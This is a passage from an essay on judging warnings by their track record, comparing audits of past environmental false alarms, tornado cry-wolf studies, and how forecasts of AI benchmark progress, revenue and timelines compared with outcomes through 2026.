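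Unlike Hansen and Tickner, they set no minimum level of evidence for calling an alarm false, and they were not neutral judges. In a journal version, *Research on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm*, Armstrong, Green and Soon (2011) write that they had already concluded that the warming alarm came from "an anti-scientific political movement" before they turned to the analogies. They recommend that governments stop funding climate research.

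Green and Armstrong's rules also make it likely that an alarm will be judged false. Their list included only alarms that predicted a catastrophe, so an alarm could score low even if a serious but smaller harm followed. For example, some people predicted that mad cow disease (BSE) would kill 10 million people by 2010 through its human form, variant CJD. About 180 people in Britain died of it. The prediction was more than 50,000 times too high, but the disease was real, and Britain slaughtered millions of cattle to keep it out of food. Green and Armstrong scored what happened after governments acted, so an alarm that led to a successful intervention would also look false.

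Some of Green and Armstrong's verdicts contradict mainstream science. In *Forecasting global climate change* (2015), they say there is no evidence that lead from car exhausts did harm in practice, but health authorities hold that it damaged children's brains. They also dismiss the evidence that passive smoking causes serious disease. They forecast that global temperatures would stay within half a degree Celsius of the 2013 average for the next hundred years, but NASA's records show that 2024 was about 0.6°C warmer than 2013.

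The statistician Andrew Gelman liked the general approach but called its execution "disturbingly flawed". He checked two cases he knew about. Green and Armstrong gave −1 to the forecast that electrical wiring causes cancer, but Gelman thinks the consensus is that wiring has no effect, which would score 0. They also gave −1 to the forecast that radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, causes lung cancer. That score implies that radon saves lives, but Gelman's understanding is that it causes several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States.

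Gelman also objects to comparing global warming with dangers such as power lines, which could have harmed only a limited number of people. He allows that small risks might teach us about large ones, but thinks the model has to include the extrapolation explicitly. The same problem arises when people compare a warning about human extinction with a food scare.

### Where the two lists overlap

Twelve subjects appear on both lists, though some match only loosely. For example, Green and Armstrong considered cell phone towers, and Hansen and Tickner considered cell phones.

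| Alarm | Green and Armstrong | Hansen and Tickner |
|---|---|---|
| Acid rain | False | Real risk |
| CFCs and the ozone layer | False | Real risk |
| Radon in homes | False | Real risk |
| Passive smoking | False | Real risk for lung cancer |
| Mercury in fish | False | Real risk |
| DDT | False | Real risk |
| Asbestos | False | Real risk in schools |
| Mad cow disease | False | Evidence open |
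| Mobile phones | False | Evidence open |
| Electromagnetic fields from wiring | False | Evidence open |
| Fluoride in drinking water | False | No regulation |
| Childhood vaccines and autism | False | No regulation |

None of Hansen and Tickner's four false positives is on Green and Armstrong's list. One of the four, swine flu, could not have been, because the list includes only predicted catastrophes that come from human activity.

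Both teams cite the same American research programme on acid rain. Green and Armstrong report that it found little environmental damage and no harm to people. Hansen and Tickner report that it found no known harm to most forests but damage to some sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir. These findings are compatible, but Hansen and Tickner counted any demonstrated harm as a real risk, while Green and Armstrong looked for a catastrophe.

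If Hansen and Tickner are right about the seven real risks in the table, at most 19 of Green and Armstrong's 26 alarms (73%) were false. But neither team drew a fair sample of alarms, so neither 5% nor 73% can serve as a base rate for AI.

### What an alarm tells you

Even an accurate share of false alarms would not be enough to judge a new one. The chance that an alarm is true depends on three numbers: how common the danger is (p), how often a real danger sets off an alarm (h), and how often an alarm sounds over something harmless (f). Bayes' rule combines them:

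P(danger, given an alarm) = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 new technologies are seriously harmful, and that people raise alarms about 80% of the harmful ones and 10% of the 980 harmless ones. That makes 16 true alarms and 98 false ones, so about 14% of alarms are true. Most alarms in this example are false, but an alarm still raises the chance that a technology is seriously harmful from 2% to about 14%. If nobody raises an alarm, the chance falls to about 0.5%.

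All these numbers are invented, and changing them changes the answer a great deal:

| Case | Harmful technologies | Alarms over harmful ones | Alarms over harmless ones | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 2% | 80% | 10% | 14% |
| Danger is more common | 10% | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| Danger is rarer | 0.1% | 80% | 10% | 0.8% |
| People miss more dangers | 2% | 40% | 10% | 8% |
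| People rarely panic | 2% | 80% | 2% | 45% |
| People panic about everything | 2% | 80% | 80% | 2% |
| Only experts' alarms count | 2% | 50% | 1% | 51% |

If people raise alarms about harmless things as often as dangerous ones, an alarm is worthless as evidence. This is the best argument that past panics discredit new ones. But under the equally plausible assumptions in the last row, an alarm is about as likely to be true as false. If experts rarely raise alarms over harmless technologies, their alarms are strong evidence even when the public's are not.

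Past panics are mostly evidence about f. They are weaker evidence about how common serious danger is among technologies like AI, or how many dangers arrived without a warning. Someone who thinks AI is much more likely to be dangerous than a typical technology could accept every example of a past panic and still take warnings about AI seriously.

Cheap precautions can still be worth taking when the percentages are this low. In the starting example, a precaution that costs a twentieth of the loss it would avert is worth taking even though 86% of alarms are false. The same precaution is not worth taking where the danger is rarer.

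### Why counts of alarms go wrong

People remember some outcomes better than others, because a failed warning makes a good story about a foolish expert, while one that came true tends to become part of the history of the disaster. Sources can also disagree about the same warning. Green and Armstrong list leaded petrol as a false alarm, while Astral Codex Ten names it as a danger that people worried about too little.

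Warnings can also prevent the event they predict. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from harmful ultraviolet light. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut CFC production. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering. Green and Armstrong count the alarm as false and point out that the sea releases far more chlorine than CFCs ever did. But rain washes most of the sea's chlorine out of the lower atmosphere, while CFCs don't dissolve in water and last long enough to reach the ozone layer.

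The Y2K computer bug is harder to classify. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Programmers say this is because they fixed the problem. Sceptics reply that countries that spent much less, such as Italy and South Korea, also had few failures. Those countries may have depended less on old software or benefited from repairs others made to shared products. The bug did cause some harm; for example, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. The fault was real, but nobody knows how much of the spending was necessary.

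Successful prevention makes alarms look less accurate than they were, most of all where people respond best to warnings. In the starting example, 16 of 114 alarms were true, so 86% were false. If people had heeded eight of the true alarms and prevented the harm, an observer would later see only eight disasters and conclude that 93% of the alarms were false.

Partly correct warnings are hard to score because the scorer has to decide how much of the warning must come true. Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines did kill large numbers of people in that decade, in Bangladesh and Cambodia for example, but nowhere near hundreds of millions, and food production per person rose. Ehrlich was right that there would be famines but badly wrong about the number of deaths, so whether his warning counts as a false alarm depends on which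 of these the scorer checks.

Finally, no one can record a warning of human extinction that came true. If people had received ten such warnings, each with a 10% chance of being right, the chance of surviving all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If the warnings had no basis, survival would be certain. In both cases, anyone alive to count would find ten failed warnings. Philosophers disagree about whether survivors may treat their survival as evidence that the risk was low. Disasters that leave most people alive don't have this problem, so the record of wars, epidemics and industrial accidents is more informative, although it concerns smaller dangers.

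### The argument from past panics

One common form of the argument is that rulers once feared coffee houses, coffee turned out to be safe, and so fears about AI are probably mistaken too. In 2024 Astral Codex Ten replied that one failed warning shows only that warnings can fail, which everyone already knew. People also worried too little about tobacco, the painkiller OxyContin and the growing tension in Europe before the First World War.

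The post suggests, more charitably, that the coffee story may be meant to remind people of many other panics, such as those over marijuana and video games. But then the person telling it would have to show that needless panics are more common than ignored dangers, which the post says nobody has done and may be impossible in principle. The two audits are attempts at half of this comparison, and their disagreement supports the post's pessimism.

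Perhaps the story is one piece of evidence among many, in which case its value depends on how the person found it. An example drawn at random from all past worries would tell us a little, but one that someone went looking for tells us almost nothing, because there was bound to be at least one. The post acknowledges that people worried about AI use the same kind of argument. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. That story can't show that superintelligent AI is possible, just as the coffee story can't show that AI is safe.

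These objections answer an argument from one example, but not the claim that people panic over nearly every new technology. If that claim is true, an alarm is weak evidence by itself, and anyone worried about AI has to give reasons that did not apply to coffee or video games.

In a 2025 post, the blogger algon33 disputes that the old warnings were false. Coffee houses did become meeting places for revolutionaries, machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did reduce people's ability to recite long poems from memory, as Socrates had feared. The blogger argues that the critics were often right about the harm but wrong about its size, and that they overlooked larger benefits. The blogger adds that the critics might not agree, because they valued some of what was lost.

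This is a useful correction, but it is generous in counting warnings as correct. Some of its examples are debatable, such as the claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. The result also depends on how much harm is required, since almost any warning about a major technology will come partly true if a small or temporary harm counts, and almost none will if only a catastrophe does. The reply is most relevant to warnings that AI will take people's jobs or weaken their skills, because earlier technologies caused similar harms. It gives little support to warnings of extinction, since none of its examples came close to that.

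Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), by Ben Landau-Taylor, makes a better case for doubt because it deals only with predictions that technology would destroy civilisation. He finds no popular fear of this kind during the Industrial Revolution. That fear began after the First World War, when many people expected the next war to end civilisation. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that air power would wipe out European civilisation. The Second World War did bring terror bombing and nuclear weapons, but Landau-Taylor estimates that it killed around 7% of Europeans, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century.

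Later fears replaced one another. People first expected nuclear explosions to end civilisation, then radioactive fallout, and then, in the 1980s, a "nuclear winter", in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Landau-Taylor says that smoke from the Kuwaiti oil fires of 1991 and Canadian wildfires in 2017 did not behave as nuclear winter models predicted. Fears of overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming followed a similar course.

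Landau-Taylor thinks these episodes share a mistake. Intellectuals show, often correctly, that some extreme version of a technology would destroy civilisation. Then they or their popularisers assume, on much weaker arguments, that the extreme version will arrive soon, and the public loses track of the qualifications. He sees the same leap in warnings about AI, and argues that surveys of researchers and elaborate models of when superhuman AI will arrive merely express a feeling in numbers. Still, he accepts that technology may one day destroy civilisation and that each prediction should be judged on its technical merits.

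Landau-Taylor's list is too short to give a useful base rate. It contains eight failures and no successes: war with new weapons, the three nuclear fears, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming. Laplace's correction gives the next prediction a 10% chance of coming true, with a 95% range from 0.3% to 34%. This assumes that all eight dangers have passed, but nuclear weapons still exist and the planet is still warming. Landau-Taylor also notes that most wealthy countries forced industry to clean up in the 1970s, so the warnings about pollution may have helped prevent what they predicted.

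It is fair to ask whether people who warn about AI have evidence that the danger is coming soon, and not only that it is possible. Those who expect powerful AI soon can point to the measured trend in METR's chart, whereas Baldwin had no such trend for the effects of bombing on civilisation. But the trend is not evidence that a capable model would harm anyone.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

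False alarms prompt unneeded precautions, and they may also make people ignore later alarms. The best evidence on whether they do comes from tornado warnings. The US National Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) report in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* that 74% of tornado warnings over the previous five years were false.

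Trainor and colleagues interviewed people within a month of severe weather about what they had done, and found that those in counties with a higher rate of false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter. Earlier studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes mostly found that false alarms made little difference to how people responded, but many relied on hypothetical situations, stated intentions or events far in the past.

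However, the residents did not seem to know the rate. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict the share people perceived, and they disagreed widely about what "false alarm" meant. The weather service doesn't announce that a warning was false, so people have to judge from what they see and hear. Their behaviour may reflect a general sense that warnings rarely lead to anything. Counties with more false alarms may also differ in some other way that affects sheltering.

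In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found more deaths and injuries where warnings had more often been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. This indirect evidence agrees with the interviews, since casualties would rise if fewer people took shelter.

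Forecasters can't simply issue fewer warnings, because they would miss more tornadoes. Suppose they warn of 75% of tornadoes and 60% of people respond. Then 45% of the people in a tornado's path take shelter because of a warning. If stricter rules cut the share of tornadoes with a warning to 60%, the response has to rise to 75% to keep the same number of people safe. Simmons and Sutter found that the effects of missing more tornadoes and of raising the response were about equal in size, and concluded that the weather service could not reduce casualties by trading one for the other.

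The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that nearly 80% of tornado warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false in 2011, a devastating year for tornadoes. The local forecaster James Spann has "no doubt" that the false alarms led to deaths. That year's tornadoes alone can't show whether he is right, because nobody knows how many more people would have taken shelter if earlier warnings had been more accurate.

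Tornado warnings are a limited guide to how people will treat warnings about AI. One agency issues them, they cover an hour or so, and residents soon learn what happened. Warnings about AI come from many people who predict different things, often without a date. Landau-Taylor thinks the public loses interest in a predicted apocalypse after 20 or 30 years, usually without anyone having refuted it, but this is his impression of history rather than a measurement.

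A cry-wolf effect would be especially troublesome for low-probability warnings. If forecasters correctly give disasters a 10% chance, about nine in ten won't happen. Listeners who remember only that a warning was given would count those as false alarms, and might ignore the warning that comes before a real disaster.

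## How have forecasts of AI progress turned out?

Tournament forecasters commit to a number and a date, so they are much easier to score than people who issue warnings. Since 2021, forecasters who extended AI's own trends have mostly scored better than those who expected slower change, at least on what AI models can do. Forecasts of AI's effects on work and transport have often predicted faster change than occurred. No tournament sorted its forecasters by whether they used base rates or trends, so the evidence about these methods comes from the reasons forecasters gave and from simple formulas that the organisers scored alongside them.

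### The MATH forecasts of 2021

In August 2021 the best AI model solved 6.9% of MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics contests. Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley, which had made the test, paid professional forecasters on a platform called Hypermind to predict the best score in June of each of the next four years (Steinhardt 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). Their median forecast for 2025 was about 52%, which surprised Steinhardt because it was so high. For June 2022 they predicted 12.7%, but the actual score was 50.3%, far outside the range they thought likely and close to their forecast for 2025. By 2025 the best models solved about 97% of a 500-problem subset.

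Google published the 50.3% result on the day the first question closed. If it had come out a day later, the record would have stood at about 7%, and the same forecast would have been too high. Because AI progress comes in jumps, a score on a single date is a noisy test of a forecast. But the forecasters were also too low on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, where they predicted 57% and the result was 68%. They were slightly too high on a test of whether models can recognise images altered to fool them.

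Hypermind's interface limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which explains part of the miss. Steinhardt had also commissioned a forecast without that limit from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. The score models reached in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023, partly by listing possible sources of improvement and estimating how much each would add. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. He had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data, but had identified most of the other sources of improvement. He ranked his forecasts level with the Metaculus crowd's and ahead of the Hypermind forecasters', though he cautions that two results are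 a small sample.

### The tournament of 2022

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons answered 172 questions. By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on the AI questions.

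| Question | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score in 2024 | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score in 2024 | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off. In the tournament's opening round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile forecast for the MATH score in 2024 was 55%, although a Google model had just scored 50%. Steinhardt thinks they had overlooked that result, perhaps because they ran out of time.

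The same people expected too much of climate technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology in general. They thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

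Across the 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as the typical individual. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the extended trend. This is the most direct evidence for extrapolation in any of these exercises, but many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules are hard to beat on such questions.

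### Todd's review and the expert panel

The institute now runs a continuing survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public to track what each group believes about AI and why (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Todd joined the panel, known as LEAP, in August 2025, and his October 2026 review compares the panel's forecasts and his own with what happened. The table also includes forecasts from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers.

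| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Longest time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most panellists | About 3 hours | Reached in spring 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most panellists | 4% | 5.7% |
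| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI solves a major open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Chance of the same by December 2027 | Todd | 7% | September 2026 |

Both of Todd's benchmark forecasts were above the panel's average. He also expected that AI would not reach 97% on FrontierMath until 2030. Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed Schmidt's July 2025 forecast as fantasy.

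Todd blames two mistakes. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or slow to its earlier rate, so he often forecast something halfway between, but progress stayed fast. He had also treated test scores as if they rose linearly. On a steady exponential, a score takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. Near the top of a test, odds are more useful than percentages. Doubling the odds of a correct answer raises a score from 50% to 67%, or from 80% to 89%. A score just above 10% can therefore reach 90% quickly without any change in the underlying pace.

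Forecasts of time horizons were also split between a slow and a fast trend. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that the longest horizon at 80% success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Doubling every seven months, the pace from 2019 to early 2025, would give 3.4 hours by the end of the year, while doubling every four months would give 6.4. The experts' median matched the older trend, though they may not have calculated it this way. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes. Todd had predicted six hours, which still looked about right in October.

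### Forecasters who expected fast progress

Unlike the panel, the 421 people who answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, expected very fast progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores their forecasts for the end of 2025.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
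|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
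| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on FrontierMath, where Todd's later forecast was far off. Those who guessed too low on Cybench tended to say that the test was hard, and they did not extend its trend. On SWE-bench, some forecasters pointed out that scores usually climb quickly in the middle of an S-curve, and their forecasts were too high.

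Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher scores than the rest but were about as accurate. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, reports on her blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue. She then forecast benchmarks too low as well. According to the blog's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), her January forecast of time horizons for the whole year already looked too low by early March.

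### Announcements that progress had stalled

The table below lists public statements since January 2022 in which a named person or publication suggested, citing evidence, that AI as a whole had stalled or reached a limit. It leaves out complaints that AI was overpriced or overrated. To avoid hand-picking failures, it includes statements regardless of what happened next. Nobody keeps a complete record of such statements, so the list still favours well-known ones.

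Marcus forecast a plateau in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) and returned to the subject in Fortune (2025). After OpenAI released GPT-5, The Conversation's *GPT-5* (2025) and The New Yorker's *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* (2025) also raised the possibility of a plateau.

| Date | Who | Evidence | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2022 | Marcus, in Nautilus | Larger models improved little on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense; a program with hand-written rules beat deep learning at the game NetHack | The best MATH score rose from 7% to 50% by the end of June |
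| Early November 2024 | Andreessen | Current models seemed to be reaching the same ceiling | In December OpenAI's o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% |
| 19 February 2025 | Marcus, in Fortune | Andreessen's remark, and Microsoft's chief executive saying that people were debating a wall | FrontierMath reached 40% by the end of the year |
| 11 and 12 August 2025 | The Conversation and The New Yorker | GPT-5 disappointed people who had expected a bigger step | FrontierMath reached 94% in September 2026 |

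The list also includes the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data in February 2026. That makes five announcements, none followed by a plateau within a year. Laplace's correction gives the next such announcement a 14% chance of being right, with a 95% range from 0.4% to 46%. Even this wide range assumes the five are independent, although three came within a single year and concerned much the same models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made an informal version of this argument in late 2024. TIME's *Is AI progress slowing down* quotes him saying that at every stage people had given reasons why scaling would stop, and that he had seen this often enough to expect scaling to continue.

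Some sceptics were partly right, since the gains from larger base models were shrinking by late 2024, before reasoning models pushed scores up again. One journalist predicted in June 2024 that the next generation of models would disappoint, but the reasoning models persuaded him that progress was continuing (Obsolete, *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*). Marcus still defends most of his 2022 article. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, he cites models' continuing errors in reasoning and tendency to make things up, but concedes that he did not foresee how well OpenAI's research tool would work.

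The best argument for a slowdown was specific to reasoning models. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026), a podcast recorded that January, explains why many specialists had become less optimistic during 2025. More than two-thirds of the gains from reasoning models seemed to come from letting them think for longer. The world has enough chips to let models think for a minute per question, but not for a hundred minutes on every question. Reinforcement learning was also very inefficient, because a model might write hundreds of pages of reasoning and learn only whether the final answer was right.

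The podcast's host was not confident in this reasoning, since companies had always found something new to scale when an older method ran out. Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex early the next month, and METR then measured the 12-hour time horizon that did not fit the earlier S-curve. An update to the podcast mentions that the argument had left out the falling cost of reaching a given level of ability. This cost drops about five- to tenfold a year, so thinking time that is too expensive at first soon becomes affordable.

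### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously read scans better than they did within five years. Nautilus reports that by 2022 AI had not replaced any radiologists. Software for spotting particular abnormalities became common, and by the end of 2024 American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology. But radiologists also deal with rare cases, combine images with a patient's history and take responsibility for the result, so a hospital that had followed Hinton's advice would have been short of staff.

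Driverless cars also arrived later than forecast, for similar reasons. In October 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he expected a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither happened. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix in 2020, and by the spring of 2025 it was selling more than 250,000 rides a week in a few American cities. Cars could handle ordinary roads long before they could deal with unusual situations. Nautilus describes a Tesla that failed to recognise a person standing in the road with a stop sign.

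Both forecasts underestimated the distance between doing a task usually and doing it almost always. METR's chart shows a smaller version of this gap. In April 2026 the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, while Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success. A job that tolerates only one error in 100,000 attempts requires far more reliability than either of these success rates.

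More recent predictions about the workplace have also been premature. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it considers the loudest predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only the prediction of a gold medal at the mathematical Olympiad had come true. The other four were Hinton's, Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Amodei's claim that it would be writing 90% of code by then, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's claim that agents would join the workforce in 2025. Loud predictions are an extreme sample, so the 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasts in general. Amodei was also partly right, since by January 2026 AI was writing more than 90% of the code at some AI companies.

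The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by 80,000 Hours, thinks models become more impressive as fast as optimists predict but more useful only as fast as sceptics predict. In 2025, reasoning models got much better at maths and code but still could not reliably book a flight. AI has also not had a large effect on GDP or employment, and most forecasters, including Todd, expected that it wouldn't. Revenue is the main exception, at about twice what even the enthusiasts in the AI Digest survey predicted.

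*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario, also ran ahead of actual progress at first. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. The scenario had the best SWE-bench score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario described the pace its writers thought most likely, but their median forecasts were later because they saw more ways for progress to go slower than faster.

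Many misses on both sides are errors of timing. State of AI Report, an annual review run by investors, describes many of its own misses this way. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. The prediction counted as a miss a year later, but it has since come true.

### How forecasters have revised their dates

Forecasts of when AI will match people generally have moved both earlier and later. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast, the Metaculus estimate for strong general AI went from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 a year later, and expert opinion then swung back towards earlier dates within weeks. Some movement both ways is reassuring, because forecasters who could predict the direction of their next revision should already have made it. Swings this large over so short a time are less reassuring. The podcast's host thinks the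 swings overshot each time and were larger than any change in what AI could do.

The LEAP panel's forecasts have moved less. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panel members in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards rate seven and electricity eight. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. On one question, the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts. They expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts expect this by 2030 and the public by 2037.

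Assuming general AI arrives before 2100, the experts' median date for it is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. To qualify, a system must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The forecasters were asked when most of the panel will agree that such a system exists, so their answers are partly predictions of other people's opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first report after critics objected to how it had presented answers of this kind, according to a discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

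The AI Futures Project has made the largest changes. During 2025 it moved its dates one to two years later, after accounting for improvements becoming harder to find. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because time horizons were doubling faster than he had assumed. The automated coder milestone is the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) brought the dates only slightly closer.

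Less than three months later, on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the next revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given only even odds of such an AI arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

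The main cause was METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed and that AI accounted for about 80% of the change. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74). Even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings, their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They then made new forecasts in several ways. Extending recent gains in AI's research judgement gives the second half of 2027, and extending the speed-up that employees report gives mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of the old model that match METR's estimate gives February 2027.

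These methods are less independent than they look, because most use data from one company. METR thought a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and at the bottom of that range AI's contribution would be only about 1.2 times. The old model gave this result a 4% probability, which is evidence against the model but also a reason to check whether the estimate is too high.

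### Do the misses discredit reference classes?

The MATH forecasts seem to have failed because forecasters chose a poor reference class. Progress on MATH had been slow, but progress on other new tests was often faster. A reader of Steinhardt's 2022 post mentioned LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication. The best MATH score rose from about 7% to 50% in a similar time. Forecasters who had used new AI benchmarks as their reference class would have allowed for such a jump, though the reader suggested this comparison only after MATH scores had jumped.

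Todd's halfway forecasts are a harder case, because Farmer and Lafond's finding that longer records give better forecasts was a reasonable basis for them. They were still too low, apparently because reasoning models changed the underlying rate of progress in 2024.

On other questions, the expectation of slow change was right about GDP, employment and the cost of clean hydrogen, and would have been right about radiologists and driverless cars. The record is therefore evidence against using ordinary rates of technological change to predict benchmark scores, but much weaker evidence against using them to predict how fast an economy absorbs a technology. Some critics argue that self-improving AI has no precedent, so only a model of its causes can forecast it. The AI Futures Project had built such a model, but within three months developments had departed from what its August version predicted.

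How strong this evidence is also depends on how independent the misses were. If the outcomes of the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' imply about 1 in 500. The results would then favour the experts' view of AI by 65 to 1. But the same few advances in language models lay behind all four outcomes. If the four always occurred together, their joint chance would be that of the least likely one, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, and the results would favour the experts by less than 4 to 1. The correct ratio lies somewhere between these two.

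The forecasts from 2025 and 2026 have the same weakness, since FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, time horizons and revenue all rose with the reasoning models. Accuracy on these short-run questions also may not carry over to questions about the distant future. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100.

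The tournament's next questions close in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, because both groups thought he probably wouldn't.

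## How should reference classes be chosen and combined?

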